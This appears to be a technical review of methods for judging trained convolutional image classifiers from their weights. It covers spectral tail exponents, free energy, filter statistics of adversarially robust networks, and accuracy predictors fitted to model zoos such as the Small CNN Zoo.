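They also proved a version of this for an idealised dataset. Each image has one of two labels and consists of patches. Some patches contain one of K patterns belonging to the image's label, and the rest contain only noise. All 2K patterns are at right angles to one another. After enough training, the stable rank of the filters comes close to 2K. With five patterns per label, it would approach 10 whether the layer had 100 filterbanks or 1,000.

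This supports reading a low stable rank as a sign of a simple task or spare capacity rather than bad training, since the networks in the theorem also classify new images almost perfectly. However, the theorem's conditions are far from practice. The number of pixels in a patch must grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of training images. Ignoring constants, that means 100 million pixels per patch for 100 images.

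### Label noise and the tail exponent

Wrong training labels barely affect a first layer's energy profile. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained networks with known proportions of wrong labels and looked for signs of those labels in the spectrum instead.

The idea is that images with the same true label share structure, so a network can separate ten classes by relying mostly on a few strong directions in its weights. Images given the same random label share no such structure, so the network has to memorise them one by one, which spreads the changes over many directions. In the first layer of a fully connected network for handwritten digits, training with true labels pushed 6.4% of the eigenvalues above the range for random weights, compared with 76% when the labels were random.

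The most detailed experiment trained that network three times at each of 21 levels of label noise. The α of one middle layer predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.984, tested each time on a noise level left out of the fit. Effective rank, which counts the directions in use much as stable rank does, reached 0.750, and the best norm only 0.149. The experiment did not include stable rank itself.

Results for convolutional networks were less clear. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, all four convolution layers developed heavy tails whether the labels were true or random. The best indicator was a fully connected layer, whose α was 2.1 with true labels and 6.1 with random ones. In a ResNet-18, the best predictor was the effective rank of one convolution layer halfway through the network, with an R² of 0.989. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from only six noise levels and Loftus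 had picked the best combination of layer and measure.

Published ranges of α would not reveal some of these failures. In the first layer of the fully connected network, α was 3.5 after training on random labels, and test accuracy was 9.9%, no better than guessing among ten digits. Loftus used Hill's estimator, which in its usual form omits the 1 at the start of the formula above, so the value on WeightWatcher's scale might be 4.5. Both values fall within *SETOL*'s range for a well-fitted layer.

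α also stopped predicting accuracy well when Loftus kept the labels clean and varied the width, depth, learning rate and weight decay instead. Across 180 combinations of these settings, α had an R² of 0.167, slightly worse than the 0.219 for the total size of the weights. The narrow range of accuracies, from 91.1% to 98.6%, makes prediction harder, but Loftus reports the same failure on CIFAR-10, where accuracies ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

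Loftus also built a detector that estimates the share of wrong labels from α. It worked fairly well on real mistakes by human annotators, with an error of 3 percentage points at about 9% label noise and 9 points at about 40%. But it first needs several networks of the same design, trained on the same images with known amounts of noise. A developer who doubts their own labels could train these networks, but someone who has only a downloaded file can't tell whether a high α comes from wrong labels, the training settings or the design.

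### A statistical explanation of heavy tails

Wilson and colleagues tried to explain why heavy tails are associated with accuracy. They treated everything before a network's final layer as a fixed set of features, and the final layer as a linear regression from those features to the labels. A standard way to judge features is to compute the probability they give the training labels, averaged over all possible final-layer weights. The negative logarithm of this probability is the free energy, which is lower for better features.

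Computing the free energy normally requires the training data. Wilson and colleagues prove that, if the final layer fits the training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights, the data drop out of the formula, apart from terms that are the same for every network trained on that dataset. What remains depends on only the eigenvalues of the final layer. With the best choice of one free parameter, λ*, it becomes

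free energy = constant + ½ ln(average eigenvalue / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

In the toy spectrum, the average is 3.8 and the geometric mean is 2.99, so the second term is ½ ln 1.27 = 0.12. It would be 0 if all the eigenvalues were equal, so a heavy tail doesn't by itself improve the score on this measure.

The link to heavy tails depends on a second step, the assumption that the spectrum belongs to a particular family of curves. Within this family, a heavier tail raises both the average eigenvalue, which increases the free energy, and the product of the eigenvalues, which decreases it. The free energy is therefore lowest at an intermediate heaviness, and networks with heavier or lighter tails should perform worse.

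They tested both parts on convolutional networks as well as language models. Across current torchvision classifiers, the free energy of the final layer had a rank correlation of −0.71 with accuracy, much stronger than the correlations for α or the norms on the same networks. But the final layer is fully connected, so this is weak evidence about the filters. The measure failed for vision transformers and for networks that use dropout, a method that switches off random inputs to the final layer during training. Among VGG networks, which use dropout, the correlation was 0.81, so lower free energy went with lower accuracy.

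The evidence for an ideal heaviness is less convincing. Wilson and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR images for 200 epochs and found that test error was lowest when the heaviness matched the predicted ideal. But they set the prediction's free parameter from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error. Because their model ties heaviness to the average eigenvalue, this choice places the ideal at that epoch's heaviness, so the match is largely built in. When they set the parameter from each epoch's own weights instead, the correlation was very poor. They acknowledge that the parameter needs tuning after the fact, which a user without test data can't do.

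They also trained a ResNet-18 on shuffled labels. After it had memorised them, the free energy of a convolution layer still had a correlation of 0.82 with the test loss across epochs. But the network was useless as a classifier at all of these epochs, so tracking test loss within one training run does not show that free energy can identify a bad network.

### Poor fits, small layers and mixed architectures

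The most basic objection to α is that the eigenvalues may not follow a power law. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) tested the fully connected layers of two older classifiers, AlexNet and VGG19. A power law with an exponential cut-off sometimes fitted better than a plain one, even where the test didn't reject the plain one. Martin and colleagues concede that estimates far above 4 are imprecise, but argue that the difference between a large and a small α is still meaningful. Loftus gives some support for this. In a typical trained network, changing the cutoff moved α between 1.47 and 1.87, yet α still ordered the noise levels consistently. If an error affects similar networks alike, they can still be compared with each other, but not reliably against a fixed limit such as 2 or 6.

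Estimates of α are much noisier for small layers. Loftus recommends at least 50 eigenvalues. With n eigenvalues in the tail, the standard error of α is roughly (α − 1)/√n. A per-position matrix from the example layer has 64 eigenvalues, so a tail of the largest 10% has six, and an α of 3 would have a standard error of about 0.8. In a standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, only 5 of the 19 convolution layers have matrices with at least 50 eigenvalues, which is another reason to doubt the compression example. One can pool the eigenvalues of all nine positions, but they aren't nine independent samples because they come from the same filters.

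A matrix's shape also affects its spectrum, even when it has plenty of eigenvalues. For random weights, the largest eigenvalue is in theory about 34 times the smallest for the 128 × 64 matrix, but only 2.6 times for the 1,152 × 64 matrix. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) shows that such differences bias estimates of how heavy the tail is. To correct this, it measures smaller matrices cut from each layer with a fixed ratio of rows to columns. This improved methods that use the spectrum to set training options layer by layer, including for image classifiers. One could use the torchvision weights to test whether it also makes α a better measure of how well finished networks were trained.

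A further problem in convolutional networks is that rescaling one filterbank changes the spectrum of the weight matrix but not the network's behavior if batch normalization cancels the change. For example, two filterbanks of unit length at right angles give eigenvalues of 1 and 1 and a stable rank of 2. Tripling the weights of one filterbank changes the eigenvalues to 1 and 9 and the stable rank to 1.11. This can also change α, which stays the same only when all the weights change by the same factor. Scaling every filterbank to unit length first would avoid the problem, but the results would no longer be comparable with published values.

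Mixing architectures can reverse a trend. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Similarly, in the current torchvision weights, a lower weighted α went with higher accuracy within the ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and DenseNet families, but with lower accuracy across all eight families together. Martin and colleagues themselves advise caution when comparing very different architectures. Comparing only networks of the same design, in the same matrix form, avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove the effect of different training settings, which was enough to make α fail in Loftus's experiments.

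## Looking for signs of adversarial robustness in the filters

Gavrikov and Keuper also compared networks of the same design to look for signs of adversarial robustness, measuring the filters of 71 public robust networks and their ordinary counterparts. The filters differed clearly in networks trained on easy image sets, but hardly at all in those trained on ImageNet.

### The 71 robust networks and their ordinary counterparts

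The robust networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences against adversarial attacks. The ranking comes with a collection of models that anyone can load with two lines of code (*RobustBench*, 2020). The 71 networks use 13 designs and contain 615,863,744 filters of size 3×3.

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The attacks could change each colour value, which usually runs from 0 to 255, by up to 8 on CIFAR images and up to 4 on ImageNet images.

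For each design, Gavrikov and Keuper trained one network in the ordinary way. Their own ImageNet networks performed poorly, so they used public pretrained ones. The table gives averages, and its last column shows the drift (D) between the two groups' filters.

| Image set | 3×3 filters per network | Ordinary networks, unaltered images | Robust networks, unaltered images | Robust networks, attacked images | D |
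|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1 million | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3 million | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% | 0.16 |
| ImageNet | 2.0 million | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 0.01 |

Ordinary networks typically get every attacked image wrong, so even 29% accuracy is a large improvement. The robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, with a gap ranging from about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 to about 18 on ImageNet.

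The CIFAR-10 value is about a thousand times the earlier ResNet-9 retraining baseline, while the ImageNet value is only about 20 times it. A factor of 20 is very little, given that different teams trained the robust and ordinary ImageNet networks with different programs.

The principal components were nearly the same in both groups, but the robust networks' filters varied along more of them. Their pooled filters therefore had a variance entropy (H) of 0.75, compared with 0.52 for the ordinary networks.

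Pooling filters from different layers can by itself raise H, so neither number is a reference value for a single layer. Suppose one layer contains only scaled copies of one pattern, and another layer contains only scaled copies of a second pattern at right angles to the first. Each layer has an H of 0, but pooling them in equal amounts gives an H of 0.30.

### First-layer filters that act as thresholds

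On both CIFAR datasets, the first layer was a clear outlier. Its filters differed strongly between robust and ordinary networks, but the difference disappeared once Gavrikov and Keuper added the second layer's filters to the comparison.

The first layers of ordinary networks had the usual mixture of edge and colour detectors. In almost all the robust networks, many first-layer filters only computed a weighted sum of the colour channels at one pixel, as a 1×1 filter would. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that these filters, combined with ReLU, act as thresholds that remove small perturbations.

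For example, suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, so 8 steps out of 255 are about 0.03. If a filterbank computes a pixel's brightness p and the normalization after it subtracts 0.5, ReLU then gives p − 0.5 for pixels brighter than 0.5 and 0 for the rest.

| Pixel | Brightness | Brightness under attack | Output under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark background | 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0 |
| Bright object | 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.27 to 0.33 |

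The attack doesn't change the output for the dark background, but it does for the bright object. With a filterbank that computes 0.5 − p, the attack changes the output for the background but not for the object, so different filterbanks can protect different parts of an image.

An edge filter is easier to disturb. If brightness rises by 0.05 from left to right, the vertical edge filter from the start of this report gives a response of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. An attacker who changes each of the six pixels under its non-zero weights by 0.03 can shift that response by 0.18, enough to reverse its sign.

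Gavrikov and Keuper checked their explanation on a WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 by another team. They compared the outputs of some of these filters for an image of a cat before and after an attack. The perturbation disappeared from different parts of the image, such as the cat or the background, depending on the channel. This makes the explanation plausible, but stronger evidence would come from replacing these filters and measuring how much robustness the network loses.

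*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had already described first layers that shrank to a few thresholding filters. Only three first-layer filters were nonzero, and the second layer relied on those three channels.

A weight-only check would probably reject such a layer because most of its filters are near zero, giving it high sparsity (S), and the rest share one shape, giving it an H close to 0. Gavrikov and Keuper also found unusually high sparsity in the first layers of robust networks. Before counting a sparse first layer as a fault, a user should check how each remaining filter's squared weights are distributed. In random filters, each of the nine positions holds about 11% of the total on average, whereas in a thresholding filter one position holds nearly all of it.

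This may be the most distinctive sign of adversarial training in a weight file, but it has been studied mainly in networks for small images. Gavrikov and Keuper did not examine the first layers of ImageNet networks, although they expected the same pattern there.

### More varied filters in the deep layers

Beyond the first layer, the difference between the groups grew with depth, and on both CIFAR datasets it peaked in the last fifth of the network. In the last layer of the ordinary WideResNet-34-10, most filters resembled a simple blur, while the robust version's filters had more varied shapes.

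All three layer measures showed this pattern on the CIFAR sets. The robust networks had far fewer near-zero filters at almost every depth, with exceptions in the first layers and in the deepest layers of the CIFAR-10 networks. H fell toward the end of the networks in both groups, but later and less steeply in the robust ones. Orthogonality rose almost steadily through the robust networks until the last tenth of their depth, but began to fall earlier in the ordinary networks.

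Orthogonality depends partly on layer size, but both groups have the same designs, so this doesn't affect the comparison.

On ImageNet, the largest difference was 70–80% of the way through the network, and later layers differed very little. Gavrikov and Keuper consider these results less conclusive because there were few models and the ordinary networks already scored close to the best possible values.

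Their explanation is that adversarial training is a harder task and uses capacity that would otherwise degenerate. If so, the filters show how much spare capacity a network has, and robustness affects them only indirectly. An ordinary network with little spare capacity would look much like a robust one, as the ImageNet networks did.

### Good filters in networks that are not robust

Gavrikov and Keuper call the filter quality of ordinary ImageNet networks "exceptionally high", yet these networks are not robust. *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that its ImageNet networks trained without adversarial training had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, even when the attack could change each colour value by only one step. Varied filters and low sparsity in an ImageNet classifier are therefore no reason to expect it to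 be robust.

In the shorter comparison in *CNN Filter DB*, Gavrikov and Keuper found that robust ImageNet models had better filters than ordinary ones, with a higher H at every depth. They go further in the paper's summary, stating that degenerated filters make networks less robust. But they compared a few robust models with a large collection of classifiers of many different designs, so some of the difference may come from the designs. The later study corrected this by comparing robust and ordinary models of the same design.

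Good filters could still be necessary for robustness, even if they aren't sufficient. Gavrikov and Keuper propose this in theory, and suggest that adversarial attacks work by activating the degenerated filters. If good filters are necessary, a user could rule out robustness in any network with poor ones.

The evidence doesn't establish that a network with poor filters can't be robust. The robust networks with only three working filters in the first layer are counterexamples, at least for that layer. For the deeper layers, the study reports averages, which could hide a robust network with many near-zero filters, and one such network would disprove the claim. There might be one among the 71 networks, since some come from work by Sehwag and colleagues on pruning robust networks. Until someone checks them individually, poor filters in a deep layer are at most a reason to doubt a claim of robustness.

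### Other differences between the two groups

Task difficulty probably accounts for much of the fall in drift. D is 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 0.16 for CIFAR-100, and network size can't explain this gap, because the networks for both average about 9 million filters. The two datasets also have the same number of images. An ordinary network uses more of its capacity when there are more classes, which leaves less for adversarial training to fill.

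The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because several things changed at once. The images are more difficult, the networks have less than a quarter as many 3×3 filters, and the attacks are half as large. Gavrikov and Keuper think the small drift is more likely to reflect the smaller networks and their weaker robustness than a real similarity between robust and ordinary filters. One could separate these causes by training a small and a large version of the same design on ImageNet, each with and without adversarial examples.

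Extra training data is another confound. Some of the robust networks, unlike their ordinary counterparts, were trained on images outside the standard training set. Training on more data can also use up a network's spare capacity, so it might produce more varied filters even without adversarial training. Weight decay matters too, because it affects how many filters shrink to near zero, and dozens of teams chose their own settings for the robust networks.

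In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained a better-controlled set of 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied eight settings, including the design, the use of extra data and the training method, which was either ordinary training or one of three kinds of adversarial training. They released pretrained models, so someone could compute S and H for pairs that differ only in training method and see how much of the difference remains.

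The comparison is also smaller than the count of 71 robust networks suggests. These networks share 13 designs, and each design has only one ordinary network to compare against, so an unusual result in that network affects every comparison for the design. The ranking favours successful models, so the study can't show what the filters look like when adversarial training fails.

### Predicting the robustness of an unseen network

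The study compared group averages, so it didn't test whether filter measures can identify a robust network or rank two networks by robustness. No published study seems to have predicted the adversarial robustness of unseen trained networks from their weights alone, though several have come close.

Kim and colleagues compared a range of measures, some based only on weights, with the robust generalization gap (robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images). The table gives Kendall's τ, which is positive when larger values of a measure tend to go with larger gaps.

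| Measure | τ over all networks | τ within one design |
|---|---|---|
| Path norm (strength of all routes from input to output) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Product of the layers' total weight sizes | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Even the best of these puts only about 68% of pairs in the correct order. The last one also requires the initial weights, which a downloaded file rarely includes.

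More importantly, a small gap doesn't mean that a network is robust. A network with 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 50% on test images has a gap of 50 points. An ordinary network with 0% on both has no gap, although it misclassifies every attacked image. Even a measure that predicted the gap perfectly would therefore rank the second network above the first.

Small weights can be misleading for another reason. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) applied adversarial training to images with random labels. Some of the resulting networks scored as less complex on norm-based measures than networks trained on the true labels, even though the random labels contained nothing useful to learn.

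It may be easier to detect the training method than the robustness it produces. For example, *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2023) tested classifiers that detect whether small, fully connected networks were trained with differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about individual training examples. Classifiers trained on networks for handwritten digits were 85% to 99.5% accurate on networks for three other image sets. However, they had more information than a weight-only check would, because they combined weight statistics with each network's performance or training settings.

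A similar detector for adversarial training seems feasible, especially with the thresholding filters as a clue, but it could mislead users about robustness. In one of Lukasik and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-9s trained against a simple one-step attack reached 52.77% accuracy under a stronger 40-step attack, but 0% under AutoAttack. A detector could correctly report that these networks had been adversarially trained, and a user would wrongly conclude that they were robust.

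Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, predict the robustness of network designs instead of finished networks. Their score uses a network's untrained initial weights and a sample of images. They scored 1,000 random designs in about 25 minutes of computing and trained the best-scoring one adversarially. It reached 49.97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 43.22% for a ResNet-18. The score isn't meant to distinguish between two weight files with the same design, though they could differ greatly in robustness.

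The model collections built for learning from weights don't yet fill this gap. Schürholt and colleagues predict the performance of unseen ResNet-18s and the shape of the loss around their weights, but not their robustness. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues point out that the networks in an earlier ResNet-18 collection differed only in their random seed and training epoch. Their own collections include backdoored networks, but a backdoor is a different weakness from sensitivity to small perturbations.

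A first test would be easy to run because the filters of the 71 networks and their robust accuracies are public. One could fit a simple model that predicts robust accuracy from S, H and orthogonality on some of the designs, then use it to rank the robust networks of the remaining designs. Including ordinary networks in the ranking would make the task too easy, since the model could succeed just by detecting which networks were adversarially trained.

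### Changing the filters to gain robustness

Gavrikov and Keuper ended their study by asking whether improving filter quality during training would increase robustness. An experiment on this would test whether filter quality affects robustness, not just whether the two are correlated. The closest work changes how smooth the filters are rather than how varied they are.

Lukasik and colleagues, including Gavrikov and Keuper, started by observing that the early layers of EfficientNet-B0, a compact classifier, came to favour smooth patterns over fine ones when the network was trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The deeper layers showed no clear difference, unlike those in the 71-network study, so where signs of robustness appear may depend on the network's design.

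They then tried to produce this preference without adversarial training. They wrote each filter as a sum of fixed cosine patterns, from completely uniform to very fine, and added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × penalty

The penalty grows as a filter contains more of the finest patterns. It also applies when the uniform pattern is weaker than the next-coarsest ones. By default it covers only the first third of the network.

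The table shows averages over five runs, with AutoAttack allowed to change each colour value by one step. "Before" is the ordinary network and "after" is one of the two versions with the penalty.

| Network and images | Unaltered images, before | Unaltered images, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 90.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 93.1% | 37.5% | 44.8% |
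| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 90.4% | 89.2% | 45.5% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 58.2% | 1.2% | 5.1% |
| ResNet-9, Tiny ImageNet | 53.2% | 51.2% | 9.6% | 10.4% |

Writing the filters as cosine patterns without the penalty raised ResNet-20's accuracy under attack only to 12.0% on CIFAR-10, so the penalty produced most of the gain. This is good evidence that filter shape can affect robustness. The effect is small, though, given that RobustBench allows changes eight times as large on the same images. On ImageNet, the penalty raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy under a weaker 40-step attack from 2.3% to 5.3%.

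Combining the penalty with adversarial training also gave modest improvements. Under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 steps, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 34.0% to 36.8%, while ResNet-20's barely changed. In a single run on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 22.3% to 24.3%. The ResNet-9 that had failed completely under AutoAttack reached 40.1% with the penalty.

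None of this supports H as a measure of robustness. The penalty suppresses some patterns more than others, which makes the variation less even and so would tend to lower H. The resulting filters also differ from the thresholding filters in robust first layers, which Lukasik and colleagues describe as "hardly smooth". In a 3×3 filter with a single non-zero weight at the centre, the uniform pattern accounts for only one-ninth of the squared weights, and the finest patterns account for the rest. The penalty therefore discourages the kind of filter that adversarial training produces.

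Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, found another case where H and robustness probably moved in opposite directions. They froze the depthwise filters of several networks at random initial values and trained only the 1×1 layers. ResNets trained this way withstood weak attacks on CIFAR-10 better than fully trained ones, as Gavrikov and Keuper's networks with frozen random filters had.

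Cazenavette and colleagues then smoothed the random filters of another design, ConvMixer, before training the rest of the network. Accuracy under the strongest attack they tried rose by more than a quarter of its previous value, with no loss on unaltered images. Unsmoothed random filters have nearly the highest possible H, and smoothing lowers it. But smoothness can't fully explain the robustness, because the fully trained filters were also smooth and gave less robustness than unsmoothed random ones.

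Their attacks took at most two steps, and such attacks can make a network look much more robust than it is. For example, Lukasik and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-20 had 50.5% accuracy under a one-step attack but 10.8% under AutoAttack. The advantage of random filters also disappeared when Cazenavette and colleagues used adversarial training.

Earlier papers had already tried controlling filter frequencies. *Exploring Frequency Domain Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) varied the shares of smooth, intermediate and fine filters in the first layer. This had little effect on ordinary accuracy but a larger effect on accuracy under common corruptions such as noise and blur. *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization* (Guo and Ouyang, 2020) made the range of frequencies each filter could use learnable and reported better resistance to adversarial changes.

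Newer work gives little reason to expect smoothness to provide general protection. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found that an L2 penalty suppresses fine patterns in the weights. Networks trained with it coped better with low-resolution images but lost accuracy faster as random noise increased. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) encourages early layers to respond similarly to an image and a blurred copy of it, but this method is meant to protect against common corruptions rather than adversarial attacks.

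*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested the idea by filtering the training images instead of the weights. Its four conditions included blurring and removing all but the coarsest detail. Each biased the network toward particular frequencies, but none made it more robust to adversarial attacks than the baseline.

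## Predicting accuracy with a model fitted to weight statistics

The checks so far compare a network with a limit or a reference group that someone has to choose. An alternative is to fit a predictor to many networks of known accuracy, so that it can estimate a network's accuracy from statistics of its weights. The estimates can be very good for networks like those it was fitted to, but a downloaded network may be quite different from those.

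### The Small CNN Zoo

In 2020, Unterthiner and colleagues trained about 120,000 networks for this purpose and released them as the Small CNN Zoo. (A "model zoo" usually means a collection of networks with records of their training.) The networks all have three convolution layers with 16 output channels each, followed by an average over all positions and a fully connected layer for ten classes. Each network has 528 filters of size 3×3 and 4,970 weights in total, including biases (the number a layer adds to each output channel).

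The networks classify greyscale images from four sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN). For each set, Unterthiner and colleagues drew 30,000 random combinations of training settings, varying the optimizer, learning rate, L2 penalty, dropout, activation function, initial weights and share of the training images used, from 10% to 100%. Every network trained for 86 epochs, even if it was not learning anything, and none used batch normalization. They excluded only the 19 networks whose training became numerically unstable.

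Each combination of settings was trained with only one random seed. Networks that differ only in their seed tend to perform almost identically, so a predictor fitted on one and tested on another could score well just by identifying the settings. Unterthiner and colleagues suspect that this happened in an earlier study, which used three seeds per combination. In that study's collection, the variance in the gap between training and test accuracy among networks differing only in seed was about a hundredth of the variance among all networks.

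### Fifty-six statistics and the R² score

For each layer, Unterthiner and colleagues computed the mean, variance and five percentiles (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100) of the weights, and the same seven statistics for the biases. With four layers, this gives 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.

The researchers fitted three types of predictor to 15,000 of the networks trained on each image set and tested them on the rest. The predictors were a linear model with its output squeezed between 0 and 1, a neural network, and gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

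The R² score compares the predictor's errors with those of always guessing the average accuracy:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictor) / (mean squared error of the average)

A perfect predictor scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. The table gives the scores for CIFAR-10.

| Input | Numbers per network | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
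| All weights | 4,970 | 0.662 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Weights of the final layer | 170 | 0.707 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
| Statistics of the whole network | 7 | 0.186 | 0.914 | 0.897 |
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.727 | 0.984 | 0.980 |

The published errors imply that the CIFAR-10 accuracies had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. R² values of 0.984, 0.914 and 0.727 therefore correspond to typical errors of about 1.5, 3.5 and 6 points. R² depends on this spread, so scores from different collections are hard to compare. On MNIST, the boosted trees had a higher R² (0.993) but a larger typical error (about 2.5 points), because the accuracies varied much more.

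Predictors given the full set of weights did worse than those given only the 56 statistics, even though the statistics can be computed from the weights. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the predictors couldn't learn to sort thousands of numbers, which computing percentiles requires. Having fewer inputs also makes a predictor easier to fit.

The linear model's low score shows that accuracy isn't a weighted sum of the statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for simple rules a person could apply, but several standard methods gave no clear, consistent answer.

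### Failed runs and working ones

Many of the networks had learned almost nothing. On the three image sets whose classes were equally common, the most frequent accuracy was around 10%, which is what guessing gives. On SVHN it was around 19%, which a network can reach by always choosing the most common digit. The best networks reached only 56% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on SVHN.

A collection like this makes a high R² easier to get. Suppose that half of the networks have an accuracy of 10% and the rest are spread evenly between 40% and 50%. A predictor that predicts 10% for every failed network and 45% for every working one has an R² of 0.987, even though it gives a 41% network and a 49% network the same prediction.

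The boosted trees did more than separate these two groups, since their ranking on CIFAR-10 had a Kendall's τ of 0.93, compared with about 0.82 for the two-way split in the example. But much of the score comes from identifying failed runs, and few people would publish a network that performs at chance. Someone choosing between two published classifiers needs a predictor that can rank working networks, and a high R² over the whole zoo is weak evidence that it can.

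None of the networks overfitted, not even those trained on a tenth of the images, probably because the networks were small. The zoo therefore can't show whether a predictor would detect a network that had memorised its training images. Unterthiner and colleagues expect the collection to be more useful for studying how networks train than for studying how well they perform on new images.

### Which features carry the signal

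The boosted trees did well with only part of this information. The table gives their R² on CIFAR-10.

| Input | R² |
|---|---|
| All weights of the first convolution layer | 0.959 |
| All weights of the second convolution layer | 0.926 |
| All weights of the third convolution layer | 0.928 |
| 14 statistics of the final layer | 0.941 |
| 28 statistics of the first and final layers | 0.971 |
| Seven training settings | 0.934 |
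| Learning rate alone | 0.015 |

The final layer, which contains no filters, was the most informative single layer, and its biases were especially useful. All biases start at zero, and networks whose biases had spread out more in the first and last layers were often more accurate. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Adam or a similar optimizer, the largest final-layer bias was below 0.1 in every failed run and in none of the others. Unterthiner and colleagues present this pattern only as a source of hypotheses.

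The training settings alone predicted accuracy nearly as well as the weights did. A predictor could therefore score well partly by inferring the settings from the weights, which would help much less with networks trained using a different program. The weights probably also reflect how a particular run turned out, since the layer statistics predicted accuracy better than the settings did.

The 56 statistics contain no information about filter shape. Shuffling all the weights within each layer would ruin a working network but leave every statistic unchanged, so the predicted accuracy would stay the same. Even the predictions of the model given all 4,970 weights depended little on their arrangement. When Unterthiner and colleagues shuffled the weights within the three convolution layers, those predictions changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average.

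The size of the weights mattered more. Dividing them all by ten changed the predictions by 11 points on average. A predictor that relies on weight size could easily misjudge networks with batch normalization, which cancels most of the effect of that size.

### Transfer to other image sets and larger networks

Unterthiner and colleagues also applied each predictor to networks trained on the other image sets, without refitting it. The table gives τ for the boosted trees.

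| Predictor fitted to | MNIST networks | Fashion-MNIST networks | CIFAR-10 networks | SVHN networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST networks | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST networks | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SVHN networks | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Even the lowest value, 0.60, means that about 80% of pairs were in the right order. This is good evidence that some signs of successful training don't depend on the images. However, the networks had the same design and range of settings throughout, and the failed runs again made the ranking easier. The predicted accuracies themselves were often far off. Most MNIST networks were more than 60% accurate but no CIFAR-10 network was, so a predictor fitted to one set gives values on the wrong scale for the other.

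Predictions transferred less well to a different design. The 216 larger networks mentioned at the start of this report were 32-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 in colour. Unterthiner and colleagues could use only the 14 statistics of the final layer because these networks have more layers than the small ones. The predictions, which reached a modest τ of 0.28 to 0.59, therefore used no information from the 3×3 filters.

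For the widest ResNets, the predictions agreed better with training accuracy (τ of 0.50) than with test accuracy (0.32). These networks could overfit, and the best reached 100% on their training images and 93% on test images. The predictor had been fitted without any overfitted networks, so it could not distinguish training accuracy from test accuracy.

Unterthiner and colleagues also tested fully connected networks of different widths. A predictor fitted to the narrowest CIFAR-10 networks had a τ of 0.76 on networks twice as wide, 0.65 on those four times as wide and 0.56 on those eight times as wide. A predictor fitted to small networks may therefore be of little use for a standard ImageNet classifier, which has thousands of times as many weights.

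### Graph-based predictors and collections of ResNet-18s

Many newer predictors treat a network as a graph, with a node for each channel and an edge for each filter. Each edge carries all nine of its filter's weights, so the predictor can use the filter's shape. The predictor repeatedly combines each node's information with that of its neighbours, then turns the whole graph into one estimate, which stays the same if a layer's channels are reordered.

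On small networks, this has brought little improvement. *Interfaces and Modules* lists τ values of 0.922 to 0.941 for six earlier predictors on small CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.933 for its own. The boosted trees had already reached 0.93 in 2020, which left little room for improvement, though the test networks may not be exactly the same.

The difference is larger for networks of a more realistic size. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained 1,600 ResNet-18s, each with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay and random seed. They saved each network every five epochs and used the 8,000 checkpoints from epochs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. To prevent leaks, they put all of a network's checkpoints in either the training set or the test set.

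They compared layer statistics like those of Unterthiner and colleagues with two graph predictors. The hierarchical predictor merges all the nodes of a layer into a single node after the first step, so the remaining steps take much less computation. The table gives τ for different amounts of training data.

| Predictor | 560 checkpoints | 2,800 checkpoints | 5,600 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.677 | 0.824 | 0.837 |
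| Graph | 0.744 | 0.886 | 0.900 |
| Hierarchical graph | 0.846 | 0.892 | 0.902 |

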